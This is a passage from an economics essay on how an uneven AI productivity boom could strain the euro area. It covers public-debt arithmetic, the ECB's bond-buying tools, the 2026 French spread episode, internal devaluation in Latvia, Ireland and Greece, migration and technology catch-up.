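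The third account, which the Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe set out in 2011, is that panic among investors can push a euro member into default. A government that borrows in its own currency can always repay, because its central bank can create the money. A euro member cannot count on that. If investors fear a default, they demand higher interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose a government owes 100 per cent of GDP. At 3 per cent interest it pays 3 per cent of GDP a year, which most governments can manage. If it had to renew all its debt at 7 per cent, it would pay 7 per cent of GDP a year, which it might not manage. Either outcome confirms what investors expected, so the same country can be solvent or insolvent depending on their expectations.

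De Grauwe compared Spain with Britain. In 2011 Britain had a larger public debt relative to GDP and an equally battered banking system, but Spain paid about two percentage points more to borrow. The events of 2012 are stronger evidence. Spain's debts were no smaller in August than in July, and its economy was no healthier, yet its borrowing costs fell because investors now expected the ECB to buy its bonds if nobody else would. Earlier help had not had this effect. The ECB had already spent around 200 billion euros on bonds and lent banks about a trillion, but it had always made clear that its bond purchases were limited. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis concludes in *Economists and Eurozone wake up calls* (Mainly Macro, 2015) that the crisis could have been far less serious if OMT had existed much earlier.

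Panic does not explain the crisis in Greece, which could not have repaid its debts in full at any plausible interest rate. It also doesn't explain why investors panicked about Spain and not Finland. Capital flows seem to me to better explain which members were vulnerable, while the lack of a lender of last resort better explains how severe the crisis became in 2011 and 2012.

### Whether the euro itself slowed growth

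If sharing a currency harms members whose economies diverge, their growth should be slower. Harry Aytug, an economist at Amazon, tests this in *United in Currency, Divided in Growth*, a January 2026 paper that compares 20 euro members with 15 other countries from 1970 to 2023. Aytug first removes each country's average growth rate and any change in growth common to all countries in a given year. Aytug then sorts the data into groups with similar income, trade, investment and education, and compares euro members with the others inside each group.

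In the main estimate, adopting the euro lowered growth in GDP per head by 0.3 to 0.4 points a year, starting almost immediately. After twenty years, the loss adds up to 6 to 7 per cent of GDP. Ten years after adoption, the reduction was 0.54 points in the poorer early members (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain) and 0.31 points in the richer ones. The average loss is about the same as the 0.3 to 0.4 points that the ECB expects fast AI adoption to add.

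The estimate rests on an assumption called parallel trends: without the euro, members and non-members in the same group would have grown along parallel paths. Nobody can observe that, and Aytug's own checks raise several doubts:

- Redrawing the sample of countries at random 200 times gives ranges about eight times as wide as the main ones. At all four horizons that Aytug reports, they include zero.
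- Aytug also pretended that members had adopted the euro in 1995 or 1997. The text describes the resulting effects as close to zero, but the table gives +1.75 and +1.56 points a year. If the table is right, members were growing unusually fast just before the euro, and some of the later slowdown was a return to normal.
- Denmark and Sweden, which never joined, show small but statistically significant "effects" of joining in 1999.
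- Other standard methods give anything from −0.8 to −6 points a year at the ten-year mark, most of them with very wide margins of error.

Aytug calls the results suggestive, and the paper's conclusion gives a lower figure of 0.2 to 0.3 points. An earlier study by Ricardo Gabriel and Ana Pessoa compared each member with an artificial twin built from countries that kept their own currencies. It found an average effect near zero, with gains for Germany and the Netherlands and losses for Italy and Portugal. The two studies rank the countries in much the same way, so the claim that the euro suited some members better than others is fairly well supported. The size of the average loss, and even whether there was one, is not well established.

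### The south after the crisis

The gaps between eurozone members narrowed again. *Eurozone Economic Integration* (Bagliano and Morana, 2024) measured how much 20 members differed on seven indicators, including unemployment, inflation and bond yields, from 1999 to 2023. The spread in unemployment rates widened sharply in the 2008–2009 recession, but by 2014 to 2019 it was about half as wide as when the euro began. It widened again in the pandemic and then fell back.

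Southern members have since done better than Germany on some measures. Spain's unemployment rate fell from about 26 per cent in 2013 to about 11 per cent in 2024, when its economy grew by more than 3 per cent while Germany's shrank. Spain has also had a current account surplus every year since 2013, so it no longer depends on foreign lenders as it did.

Similar growth rates do not restore lost income, however. If one member stagnates for six years and then grows as fast as its neighbours, the spread in growth rates returns to zero while the gap in income remains. Greece's GDP in 2024 was still well below its 2008 level.

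Bagliano and Morana also tried to identify what had made members converge or diverge. Over the long run, the main force for convergence was productivity growth in the euro area as a whole. EU budget rules widened the gaps in every recession, and looser ECB policy narrowed them. The productivity finding is mildly encouraging about AI, because a boost that reaches every member could bring them closer together. But because it concerns common growth, it provides little evidence about a boost that goes mainly to some members.

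### What carries over to AI

An AI productivity gap would start from different conditions than the euro crisis did. Before 2008, prices rose fastest in members with weak productivity growth, and credit financed the boom. In the large-gap case, by contrast, the fast member actually produces more, and the slow member's income also rises.

The push from interest rates would also be smaller. Italy's borrowing costs fell six percentage points more than Germany's as the two countries prepared to adopt the euro. Even in the large-gap case, the common rate would be only about 1.2 percentage points too low for the fast member.

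But borrowing depends on expectations as well as interest rates, and investors can be wrong about AI. Suppose firms in the fast member build data centres with savings from the slow one, and the fast member runs a current account deficit of 5 per cent of GDP for six years. It then owes 30 per cent of GDP, half of what Spain accumulated. If customers turn out to want far less computing power than expected, the lending stops, and the fast member has to cut its spending by 5 per cent of GDP. That is more than AI adds to its income in ten years in the small-gap case.

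The damage would depend partly on what the money had bought and who bore the losses. A data centre can sell services abroad, so it is better placed than a block of flats to earn the money to repay foreign lenders, but its chips lose most of their value within a few years. If shareholders paid for the data centres, they would lose money but banks need not fail, whereas losses on bank loans would bring back the link between banks and governments.

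Misallocation could return as well. An AI start-up consists mostly of software and skilled staff, so it has few buildings or machines to offer a bank as security. If banks favour large firms, as Gopinath and colleagues found in Spain, cheap credit in the fast member may go to established companies with weaker ideas.

California is more exposed to an AI investment boom than any euro member. After the dot-com crash of 2000, its tax revenue collapsed and its budget went deep into deficit, but depositors had no reason to leave Californian banks, because their money was federally insured. Deposit insurance in the euro area is still national, so after a bust of the same size, depositors would have to rely on the government whose tax revenue had just collapsed.

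## Public debt when growth diverges

A government can get into debt trouble without a property crash or a bank failure. If its economy grows more slowly than its lenders expected, a debt that once looked affordable can become too heavy. For a slow-growing member of the euro area, this could lead to a crisis, because the country has no central bank of its own to stop a run on its bonds. This is the hardest test of the third step of the argument, that a union's substitutes for separate interest rates and currencies are too weak.

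### What slow growth does to a debt

Economists measure public debt against GDP, because a government repays its debt out of taxes on GDP. Over a year the ratio changes by roughly

Δd = (r − g)d − pb

- d is debt as a share of GDP, and Δd is its change over the year.
- r is the average interest rate the government pays on its debt.
- g is the growth rate of GDP. Both r and g must include inflation, or both must leave it out.
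- pb is the primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. A positive figure is a primary surplus.

Interest adds to the debt, and the economy grows at rate g. If the interest rate equals g and the primary budget is balanced, the ratio of debt to GDP stays constant.

Suppose a slow member owes 135 per cent of GDP, slightly less than Italy does, and AI raises the interest rate across the union by 0.5 points but this member's growth by only 0.2. The gap between its interest rate and its growth rate widens by 0.3 points. To hold its debt ratio steady, the government needs a primary surplus about 0.4 per cent of GDP larger (0.3 per cent of 135) in every year that the wider gap lasts. A fast member that owes 60 per cent of GDP, and whose growth rises by 1 point, can hold its ratio steady with a surplus 0.3 per cent of GDP smaller. Both members are richer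 because of AI, but the slow one has a smaller share of its income to spend on schools and hospitals.

In the simplest growth models, the union's interest rate rises by the average of the two members' extra growth, which is 0.3 percentage points for the small gap and 2.2 for the large one.

| | Change in r − g, slow member | Extra surplus, slow member (debt 135%) | Change in r − g, fast member | Extra surplus, fast member (debt 60%) |
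|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Small gap, gains spread evenly over sectors | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Small gap, extra gains all in tradables | +0.25 | +0.3 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Large gap, gains spread evenly over sectors | +1.2 | +1.6 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Large gap, extra gains all in tradables | +3.0 | +4.1 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

The tradables rows are worse because in them the slow member's inflation has to stay below 2 per cent for a decade. Its GDP in euros grows more slowly while its debts in euros stay the same, so internal devaluation, which is supposed to help a member in trouble, increases the burden of its old debts.

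The small growth gap has little effect on public debt, but the large one would require the slow member to raise its surplus by 4 per cent of GDP for ten years to keep its debt ratio stable. That increase is about as big as the tightening that euro governments made together between 2010 and 2014. If the interest rate and the growth rate started out equal and the government did nothing, its debt would rise from 135 per cent of GDP to 152 per cent in the even case and 181 per cent in the tradables case.

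All this assumes that AI raises interest rates. Lane doubts that anyone can yet say whether it will, and if rates stayed the same, even the slow member's 0.2 points of extra growth would reduce its debt burden. Higher rates also raise a government's interest costs only gradually, while extra growth helps at once. If a government renews an eighth of its debt each year, a rise of 0.5 points adds only 0.06 points to its average rate in the first year. In the first example, the slow member's finances would therefore improve for about three years before worsening.

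The danger is greatest where high debt and slow AI adoption coincide. In autumn 2025 Greece owed about 150 per cent of GDP, Italy 138, France 117, Belgium 107 and Spain 103, compared with 63 in Germany and 88 in the euro area as a whole. In the ECB's survey, Italy lagged on the share of firms using AI and France on how deeply firms use it. Greece was about average on both, so the most indebted member is not necessarily a slow adopter.

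### When fear of default comes true

Lenders can do the same damage much faster, as the panic of 2010–2012 showed. The debt equation helps show which governments they can threaten. Suppose a government's GDP grows by 3 per cent a year including inflation, and its voters will not tolerate a primary surplus above 3 per cent of GDP for long. If lenders are confident and charge 3.5 per cent, a government with debt of 135 per cent of GDP needs a primary surplus of only 0.7 per cent of GDP to keep that ratio stable, which it can easily manage.

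Suppose lenders come to believe that each year brings a one-in-twenty chance of losing 40 per cent of their money. That is an expected loss of 2 per cent a year, so they raise the interest rate from 3.5 to 5.5 per cent. The surplus needed to hold the debt steady rises to 3.4 per cent, more than voters will accept, so the fear proves justified. A government that owes 60 per cent needs a surplus of only 1.5 per cent at the higher rate, which it can manage, so the fear is unfounded. With these numbers, the dividing line between the two kinds of government is a debt of 120 per cent of GDP (3 divided by 0.025).

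If the gains from AI are uneven across members but spread evenly over sectors, the slow member's debt line falls from 120 per cent of GDP to about 115 per cent in the small-gap case and 81 per cent in the large one. Spain, Belgium and France all have debt between 81 and 120 per cent, so they would be over the line in the large-gap case if they were slow members. The inputs are invented, so the exact figures mean little, but slower relative growth always lowers the line.

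### A promise to buy bonds

The ECB's OMT programme of 2012 showed that a promise to buy bonds can calm lenders before the bank buys any. In July 2022, as it began to raise interest rates, the ECB created a second tool of this kind, the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI). The ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022) sets out that the bank may buy a member's bonds from investors when its borrowing costs rise more than conditions in the country justify. The bonds must have one to ten years left to run, and the ECB has set no limit on purchases in advance. If the government defaults, the ECB will take losses on the same terms as private lenders, so they need not fear that it will be repaid first.

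The ECB considers four conditions:

1. The country keeps to the EU's budget rules. A government that the EU has placed under an excessive deficit procedure, its process for countries that borrow too much, can still qualify unless the other governments have found that it failed to act on their recommendations.
2. It has no severe economic imbalances, such as a very large external deficit, or is at least correcting them.
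3. Its debt is sustainable, in the light of analyses by the European Commission, the IMF, the euro area's rescue fund and the ECB itself.
4. It keeps the promises it made in return for money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and follows the Commission's budget recommendations. The recovery fund makes its last payments at the end of 2026, so the first half of this condition will soon have little left to apply to.

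Meeting the conditions does not entitle a country to help. They are "an input" into the decision of the ECB's Governing Council, which also has to judge the state of the markets and whether purchases would be proportionate. BNP Paribas noted at the time that the Council had kept the right to decide eligibility "in sovereignty". This vagueness has the advantage that speculators don't know how far they can push, but governments and ordinary lenders don't know either. Aurore Lalucq, who chairs the European Parliament's economic committee, complained about the vague criteria at the *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde* (2025), where Lagarde, the ECB's president, said the bank had never used either the TPI or OMT. It still had not done so in early October 2026, when the French bond market was in turmoil, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *法德国债利差飙升至欧债危机以来新高，欧央行面临“噩梦情景”*.

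### Spending paths and the rescue fund

The first condition ties the TPI to budget rules that the EU reformed in 2024. Under the new rules the Commission draws up a spending path for every government with a debt above 60 per cent of GDP or a deficit above 3 per cent. The path runs for four years, or seven if the government promises reforms and investment, and has to leave the debt on a plausible downward course for the decade after that. Governments that owe more than 90 per cent must also cut the ratio by an average of one point a year. The yearly limit works out as

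growth of spending = potential growth + inflation − (yearly improvement in the primary balance / primary spending as a share of GDP)

Spending here leaves out interest and a few other items, and a government that raises taxes is allowed to spend more. Potential growth is the Commission's estimate of the growth rate the economy can sustain.

A government might have primary spending of 45 per cent of GDP, potential growth of 1 per cent, inflation of 2 per cent and a required budget improvement of 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. Its spending may then grow by 1 + 2 − 0.5/0.45, or about 1.9 per cent a year. If the Commission later decides that AI will raise the country's growth by less than it had assumed, it might lower potential growth to 0.7 per cent. With debt of 135 per cent of GDP, the government would then need a final surplus 0.4 per cent of GDP larger, which adds 0.1 to each of the four yearly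 improvements. The limit on spending growth would fall to about 1.4 per cent. Most of that cut keeps spending in step with a smaller economy, but the rest is extra tightening, and a higher forecast for interest rates would add to it.

The squeeze is delayed because governments normally keep the same spending path until they submit their next plan. The EU has also loosened the rules for defence spending, as the German member of the European Parliament Markus Ferber pointed out at the 2025 hearing. Even so, the rules and the TPI work badly together for a slow-growing member. Lower growth tightens its spending path, which makes the path harder to keep to, and a government that departs from it may lose access to the TPI just when lenders start to worry.

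A government that struggles to borrow could then turn to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund. The ESM borrows from investors against capital that the members have pledged. It can lend up to 500 billion euros, of which more than 400 billion is uncommitted. It can lend to a government that investors no longer lend to, open a credit line for one that might lose access to investors, buy government bonds or pay for bank rescues. The government has to accept conditions in return, and the members normally have to agree unanimously. The ECB can buy a government's bonds under its Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI) without an ESM programme, but its Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) require one.

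The ESM's spare 400 billion euros is plenty for a small member, but France alone could use it up. Ana Boata of the insurer Allianz Trade, whom 杨 quotes, estimates that about 5 billion euros of the ECB's French bonds mature each month, equal to 20 per cent of France's new borrowing. That implies France must sell about 300 billion euros of bonds a year, so the ESM's spare money would last it 16 months. Unanimity could be the tighter limit. In BNN Bloomberg's *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026), the Citi economist Giada Giani thinks Europe's institutions are stronger than 15 years ago, but that "re-emerging Euroscepticism is a constraint" on a common response.

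### Whether rescue tools weaken reform

Some critics think such tools are themselves a danger because they create moral hazard. A government that expects the ECB to hold down its interest rate has less reason to cut its deficit or reform its economy. The Irish Times' *ECB at critical point in advance of strategic reshuffle of key personnel* (2026) treats this as the limit on what the ECB can do for financial stability. Events in autumn 2026 lend the worry some support. As the spread on Italian bonds widened, Italy's government trimmed its defence budget to get its deficit below 3 per cent of GDP, which it might not have done if it had been sure of the ECB's help.

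Pressure from lenders is an unreliable check on government borrowing. Lenders charged Greece almost the same as Germany for years while Greek deficits grew, then withdrew within months. The ECB's bond-buying backstop, the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI), ties help to the EU's budget rules. When the ECB announced it, the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argued that this condition gives the Commission and the other governments a stronger means of enforcing those rules. Lenders have also continued to respond to risk since the TPI was introduced. Four years later, they demanded the highest premium on French bonds since 2011.

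An AI gap is another reason to doubt the value of market pressure. A government that must cut spending quickly finds it easier to cut training, research and digital equipment than pensions, but a member that is behind on AI needs that investment to catch up. Lagarde told the Parliament that the effect of Germany's new borrowing on its finances would depend on how it invested the money. Lenders who look only at next year's deficit will not consider how the money is spent. I think there is a strong case against a backstop without conditions, but a fairly weak one against the TPI as the ECB designed it.

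### Panic and a lasting fall in growth

More seriously, the TPI may not apply at all. It is meant to prevent rises in borrowing costs that a country's economic fundamentals do not justify, and the ECB must stop buying the country's bonds if it decides that persistent tensions come from those fundamentals. If AI permanently lowers one member's growth relative to the interest rate it pays, lenders have a sound reason to charge it more.

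France in 2026 is an example of how the ECB handles a case of this kind, though AI played no part in it. France had a deficit of 5.4 per cent of GDP, a government struggling to pass a budget, street protests and a presidential election due in 2027. On 22 October its ten-year yield was 5.11 per cent, 1.74 percentage points above Germany's. By 2 December the spread had narrowed to 1.30 points, the lowest in two months (每日经济新闻's *法国10年期国债风险溢价降至130个基点，为两个月来首次* (2026)). Once France had refinanced all its debt, a spread of 1.74 points would cost it about 2 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 1.6 per cent for the slow member in the large-gap case with even gains.

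The ECB held back, and Lagarde said the first steps had to come from Paris (Euronews' *Could France's bond turmoil force the ECB's hand?* (2026)). The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, said the ECB would use the TPI only for reasons of monetary policy (Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Nagel*). France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, did not ask for help and said the aim was to avoid ever having to (trend's *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm* (2026)). The Danske Bank strategist Piet Christiansen found the ECB's position confusing, and thought that France's finances justified a wider spread but that the ECB would have to act anyway if the spread stopped its interest rate from working normally in France.

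A spread can be partly justified and partly the result of panic. In the large-gap case, slower relative growth costs the slow member 1.6 per cent of GDP a year, and the two extra percentage points of interest that frightened lenders charge cost it another 2.7 per cent. The TPI could in principle remove the second cost and leave the first, but nobody can observe how much of a spread is due to panic.

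France was paying more than Italy to borrow, despite Italy's higher debt. Debt arithmetic explains the difference quite well, since Italy had a small primary surplus while France had a primary deficit of around 3 per cent of GDP. *Paris vis-à-vis “Double Tightening”*, in the newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), instead takes the difference as a sign that the euro's design was to blame, but Italy has the same currency and central bank.

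The maturity of the bonds may be a better clue, because a growth gap builds up over decades and so should mostly raise the cost of long-term borrowing. The French spread on two-year bonds jumped from 0.2–0.3 points to 0.7–0.8 in about a week around the start of October 2026, and *Ce n'est pas la France qui quitte l'euro* (Hybrid Economics, 2026) called on the ECB to step in. Slow growth cannot explain a jump like that. The coming election might, since lenders could reasonably fear what a new government would do within two years.

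High inflation makes intervention more awkward. Euro area inflation was close to 4 per cent that autumn and the ECB had raised its rate in June and September, so buying bonds would have seemed to contradict its policy. The ECB can reduce this conflict by buying one member's bonds while letting others' mature, and it committed in 2022 to keep TPI purchases from permanently enlarging its total holdings.

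### States that owe little

American states avoid most of this problem because they owe little. State governments together owe about 4 per cent of US GDP, and nearly every state has to balance its day-to-day budget by law. For a slow state with a debt of 5 per cent of its GDP, the large gap relative to even gains would require an extra surplus of 0.06 per cent of GDP, compared with 1.6 per cent for the euro member. Including unfunded pension promises might raise the debt of a heavily indebted state such as Illinois to 20 per cent of its GDP, and the extra surplus to about 0.25 per cent.

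Congress refused to take over the debts of eight US states that defaulted in the early 1840s after borrowing heavily for canals, railways and banks. It has kept to that practice since, although no law forbids a rescue. The EU treaties, by contrast, contain a clause against taking on another member's debts, yet in 2010 the euro governments lent Greece the money to pay its creditors.

The American custom of not bailing out states is credible partly because a state's default would do limited harm. The federal government provides Social Security, Medicare, defence and deposit insurance, so these would continue, and no single state is responsible for the very large federal debt. A default by Italy, which owes more than 3 trillion euros and provides the equivalent services itself, would threaten banks across the continent. The euro area would have to move much of this spending, and the accompanying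 debt, to the centre before it could adopt the American custom.

Canadian provinces lie somewhere between the two. They run their own hospitals and schools, and Ontario and Quebec each owe around 40 per cent of their GDP. Under the large gap, a slow-growing province with that much debt would need an extra surplus of about 0.5 per cent of GDP, which would strain its budget but not cause a debt crisis.

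## Wages, migration and catching up

A slow member that gets no help from the ECB and no money from its partners can still adjust. It can lower its wages and prices relative to the rest of the union, its people can move to where the jobs are, and its firms can copy the technology that put the fast member ahead.

### Latvia, Ireland and Greece after 2008

Ireland, Greece and Latvia all adjusted through wages at about the same time. Ireland and Greece used the euro, while Latvia had its own currency, the lats, and kept it pegged to the euro throughout the crisis. Olivier Blanchard explains in *Lessons from Latvia* (2012) that the government kept the peg because it wanted to adopt the euro later and because 90 per cent of domestic loans were in euros, which a cheaper lats would have made harder to repay.

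| | Latvia | Ireland | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 21% | nearly 10% | 26% per person |
| Unemployment, before and at its worst | 6% and about 20% | 5% and 15.5% | about 8% and over 27% |
| What lowered labour costs | wage cuts, later higher productivity | job cuts and some wage cuts | wage cuts |
| Output back at its old peak | 2017 | about 2014 | not by 2025 |

The figure for Latvian output comes from *Phoenix from the Ashes* (Bakker 2018). Ireland's fall looks mild partly because Irish GDP includes multinational profits. Excluding them, income fell by more than 15 per cent.

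Unit labour costs can fall because wages fall or because each worker produces more. In a slump, output per worker often rises because firms have laid people off. Kang and Shambaugh (2014), in *The Rise and Fall of European Current Account Deficits*, separated the effects of wages and productivity. In Ireland, unit labour costs fell by about 20 per cent in five years, through wage cuts and job losses. In Portugal and Spain, wages hardly moved, and most of the fall came from job losses. In Greece, wages fell steeply, but output fell even faster than employment, so lower productivity offset part of the effect of the wage cuts on unit labour costs.

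Even the Irish improvement may mostly reflect a change in the mix of industries. McDonnell and O'Farrell, in *Internal devaluation and labour market trends during Ireland's economic crisis*, attribute it largely to the collapse of construction, which uses a lot of labour. Suppose labour costs 80 cents per euro of output in construction and 20 cents in every other industry. If construction shrinks from 20 to 10 per cent of output, the average falls from 32 to 26 cents, or by about 19 per cent, even though no exporter's labour costs have fallen.

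Governments could cut their own employees' pay, but private pay followed slowly. Irish public servants lost 14 per cent of their pay on average, according to Social Europe's *Ireland's recovery*, and Latvia cut public pay sharply. Darvas (2011), in *A tale of three countries*, found that private wages in both countries had hardly changed. Iceland, the third country in the study, had the largest banking collapse but let its currency fall and lost the fewest jobs.

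Greece went furthest in forcing private wages down. In 2012 the government cut the minimum wage by 22 per cent and moved most wage bargaining from whole industries to single firms. *Greece and the Troika* (Belke and Gros, 2017) shows that wages became more responsive to unemployment, but does not attribute this change to the reforms. Employment still fell by nearly 24 per cent between 2009 and 2013, and since then more than half of the unemployed have been out of work for a year or longer, according to IZA World of Labor's *The Greek labour market, 2000-2024*. Greek output in 2025 was almost 14 per cent below its 2008 peak.

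Gourinchas, Philippon and Vayanos (2016), in *The Greek crisis*, use a model of the Greek economy to estimate that output would have fallen by 20 per cent relative to its trend, instead of 33, if prices and wages had been twice as flexible. They attribute about half of the actual fall to budget cuts, which Greece could not have avoided. They also find that prices fell much less than wages, probably because Greek firms faced too little competition to pass on their savings. When shops and exporters keep the savings from a wage cut as profit, workers become poorer without the country's goods becoming any cheaper.

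### Why falling prices make debts heavier

A worker who owes 120,000 euros and earns 30,000 owes four years' pay. If wages fall by 20 per cent, the same loan is five years' pay. Internal devaluation does the same to a government's debt. If the government borrows nothing new,

new debt ratio = old debt ratio / ((1 + inflation) × (1 + growth))

If prices fall by 5 per cent and output by 20 per cent over several years, a debt of 130 per cent of GDP rises to 171 per cent. Greece's debt reached around 180 per cent of GDP in 2015, even though its private lenders had written off a large part of it. The same falls would raise a debt of 10 per cent of GDP to only 13 per cent. Latvia owed less than 10 per cent of GDP when its crisis began, so it could let prices and output fall without frightening its lenders.

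More flexible prices therefore helped Greece less than they would have helped a country with little debt. In *The Analytics of the Greek Crisis*, the longer version of the Greek study, output recovers faster when prices follow wages down more closely, but the government's debt worsens and it has to cut spending further.

Blanchard listed other advantages that Latvia had and southern Europe lacked. Exports were about half of GDP, so a gain in competitiveness had a large effect. Income per head was half the EU average, which left plenty of room to raise productivity. Swedish banks owned much of the banking system and kept lending. Voters also tolerated the cuts, perhaps because they remembered the end of central planning. Output still took ten years to return to its old level, and by then emigration and an excess of deaths over births had reduced the population by about an eighth.

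### How far wages would have to fall

The three countries had to undo a wage boom. An AI gap would not start with one, so the slow member may never need to cut pay. In the large-gap case, with gains spread evenly across sectors and inflation at 2 per cent everywhere, productivity would justify pay rises of about 5.4 per cent a year in the fast member and 3 per cent in the slow one. If all the extra gains came in tradables, pay in the slow member could still rise by a little over 1 per cent a year.

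Labour costs in the slow member would become too high if its workers got the fast member's pay rises, as East Germans largely did after reunification. This could happen because companies that operate in both places may want one pay scale, and trade unions may demand equal pay for the same job. After ten years, labour costs in the slow member would be 27 per cent too high in the large-gap case, and wages would have to fall by 21 per cent to correct that. In the small-gap case they would be 2 per cent too high, which could be corrected by skipping one pay rise.

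Correcting a 27 per cent error would probably take much longer than building it up. Kang and Shambaugh studied wages in ten industries in each of seven countries. For every 10 points by which an industry's wages had outgrown others' before the crisis, its total wage growth over the first three years of adjustment was only 0.5 to 1.9 points lower. Countries without a previous wage boom had even less room to slow wage growth, and relied more on job cuts. A slow member would lose far less by keeping pay rises in line with its own productivity growth from the start, which is achievable because nobody's pay has to fall.

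A single industry could be worse off than the average. If accountants in the fast member use AI to cut their fees by 10 per cent, a competing firm in the slow member must match the cut or lose clients. If wages are 60 per cent of its costs, it would have to lower pay by 17 per cent to match.

### Moving to where the jobs are

Mundell proposed migration as a substitute for exchange rate changes, and for a long time the United States seemed to show that it works. *Regional Evolutions* (1992), by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz, used four decades of data on American states to trace what happens when a state loses jobs relative to the rest of the country. In the first year, for every 100 jobs lost, about 30 more people were unemployed and 5 had stopped looking for work. The other 65 had left or had decided not to come. After five to seven years the state's unemployment rate was back to normal,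 but the jobs had not returned. Wages fell for a while, but this attracted few employers, so unemployment recovered mainly through migration.

Americans have since become less mobile. In the early 1980s about 3 per cent moved to another state each year, and by the 2010s about half that share did. Part of the measured drop comes from a change in how the Census Bureau fills in missing answers. But Mai Dao, Davide Furceri and Prakash Loungani found in 2017 that migration between states had also become less responsive to local job losses since the early 1990s, while in Europe it had become more responsive.

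Migration within Europe started from a much lower level. Around 2010, OECD economists estimated that 0.3 per cent of the EU's population moved to another member country in a year, while 2.4 per cent of Americans moved to another state. Economists at the European Commission found in 2014 that migration absorbs about a quarter of a country's job losses within a year. At that rate, about 25 people would leave after 100 jobs were lost, compared with 65 in the American estimate, although the two studies differ in method. Language is an obvious obstacle, and so are national rules on pensions and professional licences. AI translation could lower the language barrier.

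Irish and Latvian workers left in large numbers after 2008, which held unemployment down but also made the recovery look stronger than it was. Bakker notes that Baltic incomes per head recovered partly because there were fewer people of working age. A government still owes the same amount after workers leave, so its debt grows relative to GDP. If a slow member owes 135 per cent of GDP and loses people who produced 5 per cent of its output, it then owes 142 per cent.

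Almost nobody will move for a 2 per cent income gap, so migration is irrelevant to the small-gap case unless one industry collapses. The 27 per cent lead in the large-gap case is a real reason to move, but most Greeks have stayed in Greece even though the average income per head in the EU is 46 per cent higher. The likely result is a steady trickle of young graduates out of the slow member, where firms need them to adopt AI.

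### How long local losses last in a federation

Evidence from the growth of Chinese imports to the United States suggests what happens when people do not move. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. Towns that made furniture or textiles faced far more Chinese competition than those that made aircraft. The economists used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict each area's exposure, in order to rule out domestic causes such as falling American demand for furniture.

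Competition from Chinese imports stopped growing around 2010, but in 2019 the most exposed places still had fewer people in work and lower incomes than similar places. Across the United States, the competition lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 1.5 percentage points. About 86 per cent of that loss was not offset by other work and so reduced total employment. Among people born in the United States, only those aged 25 to 39 left the affected places in noticeable numbers. Losses were worst where few people had degrees and one industry dominated.

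A 2025 study that followed individual workers found that many of the places exposed to Chinese import competition had begun to add jobs after 2010, mostly in services such as health care and education. Young people, women and immigrants took those jobs. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and did not recover. A region's employment rate can therefore improve while the people who lost out are no better off.

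All of this happened inside a federation with one language, one currency and federal benefits. AI may do less lasting damage in some respects, because the jobs most exposed to it are in offices, often in large cities with many other employers, and graduates move more readily than factory workers. It could also do more, because software spreads faster than traded goods. Older office workers, such as an accountant of 55, may fare about the same as the factory workers did.

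### Copying the technology

A slow member that catches up needs neither lower wages nor emigration, and its lag can be measured in years. In the large-gap case, its income after ten years equals the fast member's after just under three, so it is about seven years behind. In the small-gap case, it is five years behind. The two cases differ far more in the value of the technology than in the length of the lag. If the slow member's firms copied everything the fast member's firms did two years later, the income gap would be about 7 per cent in the large-gap case and less than 1 per cent in the small-gap case. The gap would disappear once AI's gains levelled off.

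Factories needed about forty years to get large gains from the electric motor, because their owners first had to rebuild them around it. AI, by contrast, runs on computers that firms already own, takes instructions in ordinary Greek or Portuguese, and improves when the supplier updates it. More than half of euro area workers already use it, and Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44 per cent do so every week and 18 per cent every day.

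Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* makes the pessimistic case. Thirty American metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of AI-related job advertisements. Use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude was 3.82 times the level expected from population in Washington, D.C., and 0.21 times in Mississippi. Brookings also cites research by Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully across the country and that the pioneering places keep the best jobs for decades. But the 50-year estimate is based on where employers hire people to work with a technology, and a dentist in Mississippi can use AI without hiring anyone.

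Most of the delay comes from what a firm needs besides the software, starting with skills, because the easy uses of AI bring the smallest gains. In an ECB survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries, workers saved the most time in programming, data analysis and automating repetitive tasks, and less in the more common tasks of looking things up and drafting text (The Brussels Times, *AI makes its way into the office but is yet to transform productivity*, 2026). Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, argue that the gains for the whole economy come from intensive use, which remains rare. Firms also need their records in a form that AI can read. Ferrando and colleagues report that the barriers include old computer systems and worries about data and privacy.

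AI use varies with firms' age as well as their size. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that smaller firms lagged behind larger ones in every country studied. The ECB (2026) found that about 45 per cent of large firms make moderate or significant use of AI, compared with 38 per cent of all firms, but that the share with significant use is much the same at every size. Among firms less than five years old, 56 per cent are moderate or significant users. On this evidence, a country with many small firms would be slow to adopt AI if those firms are old, but not necessarily if many are start-ups. Greece has many old, small firms, and the OECD recommends better access to finance so that its smaller firms can invest in advanced technology.

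Wage cuts make it harder for a lagging member to catch up in productivity. A firm that pays 12 euros an hour will buy an AI tool that costs 10 euros for every hour of work it saves, but it will not if wages fall to 9 euros. Internal devaluation may save jobs this way, but it also keeps productivity low. A government that wants its firms to catch up would do better to hold wages steady and pay for training.

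### What the EU is doing

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, aims to mobilise 200 billion euros, mostly from private investors. Of this, 20 billion is for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Smaller AI factories, built around public supercomputers, offer computing time to start-ups and researchers. The plan also covers data, training and simpler rules.

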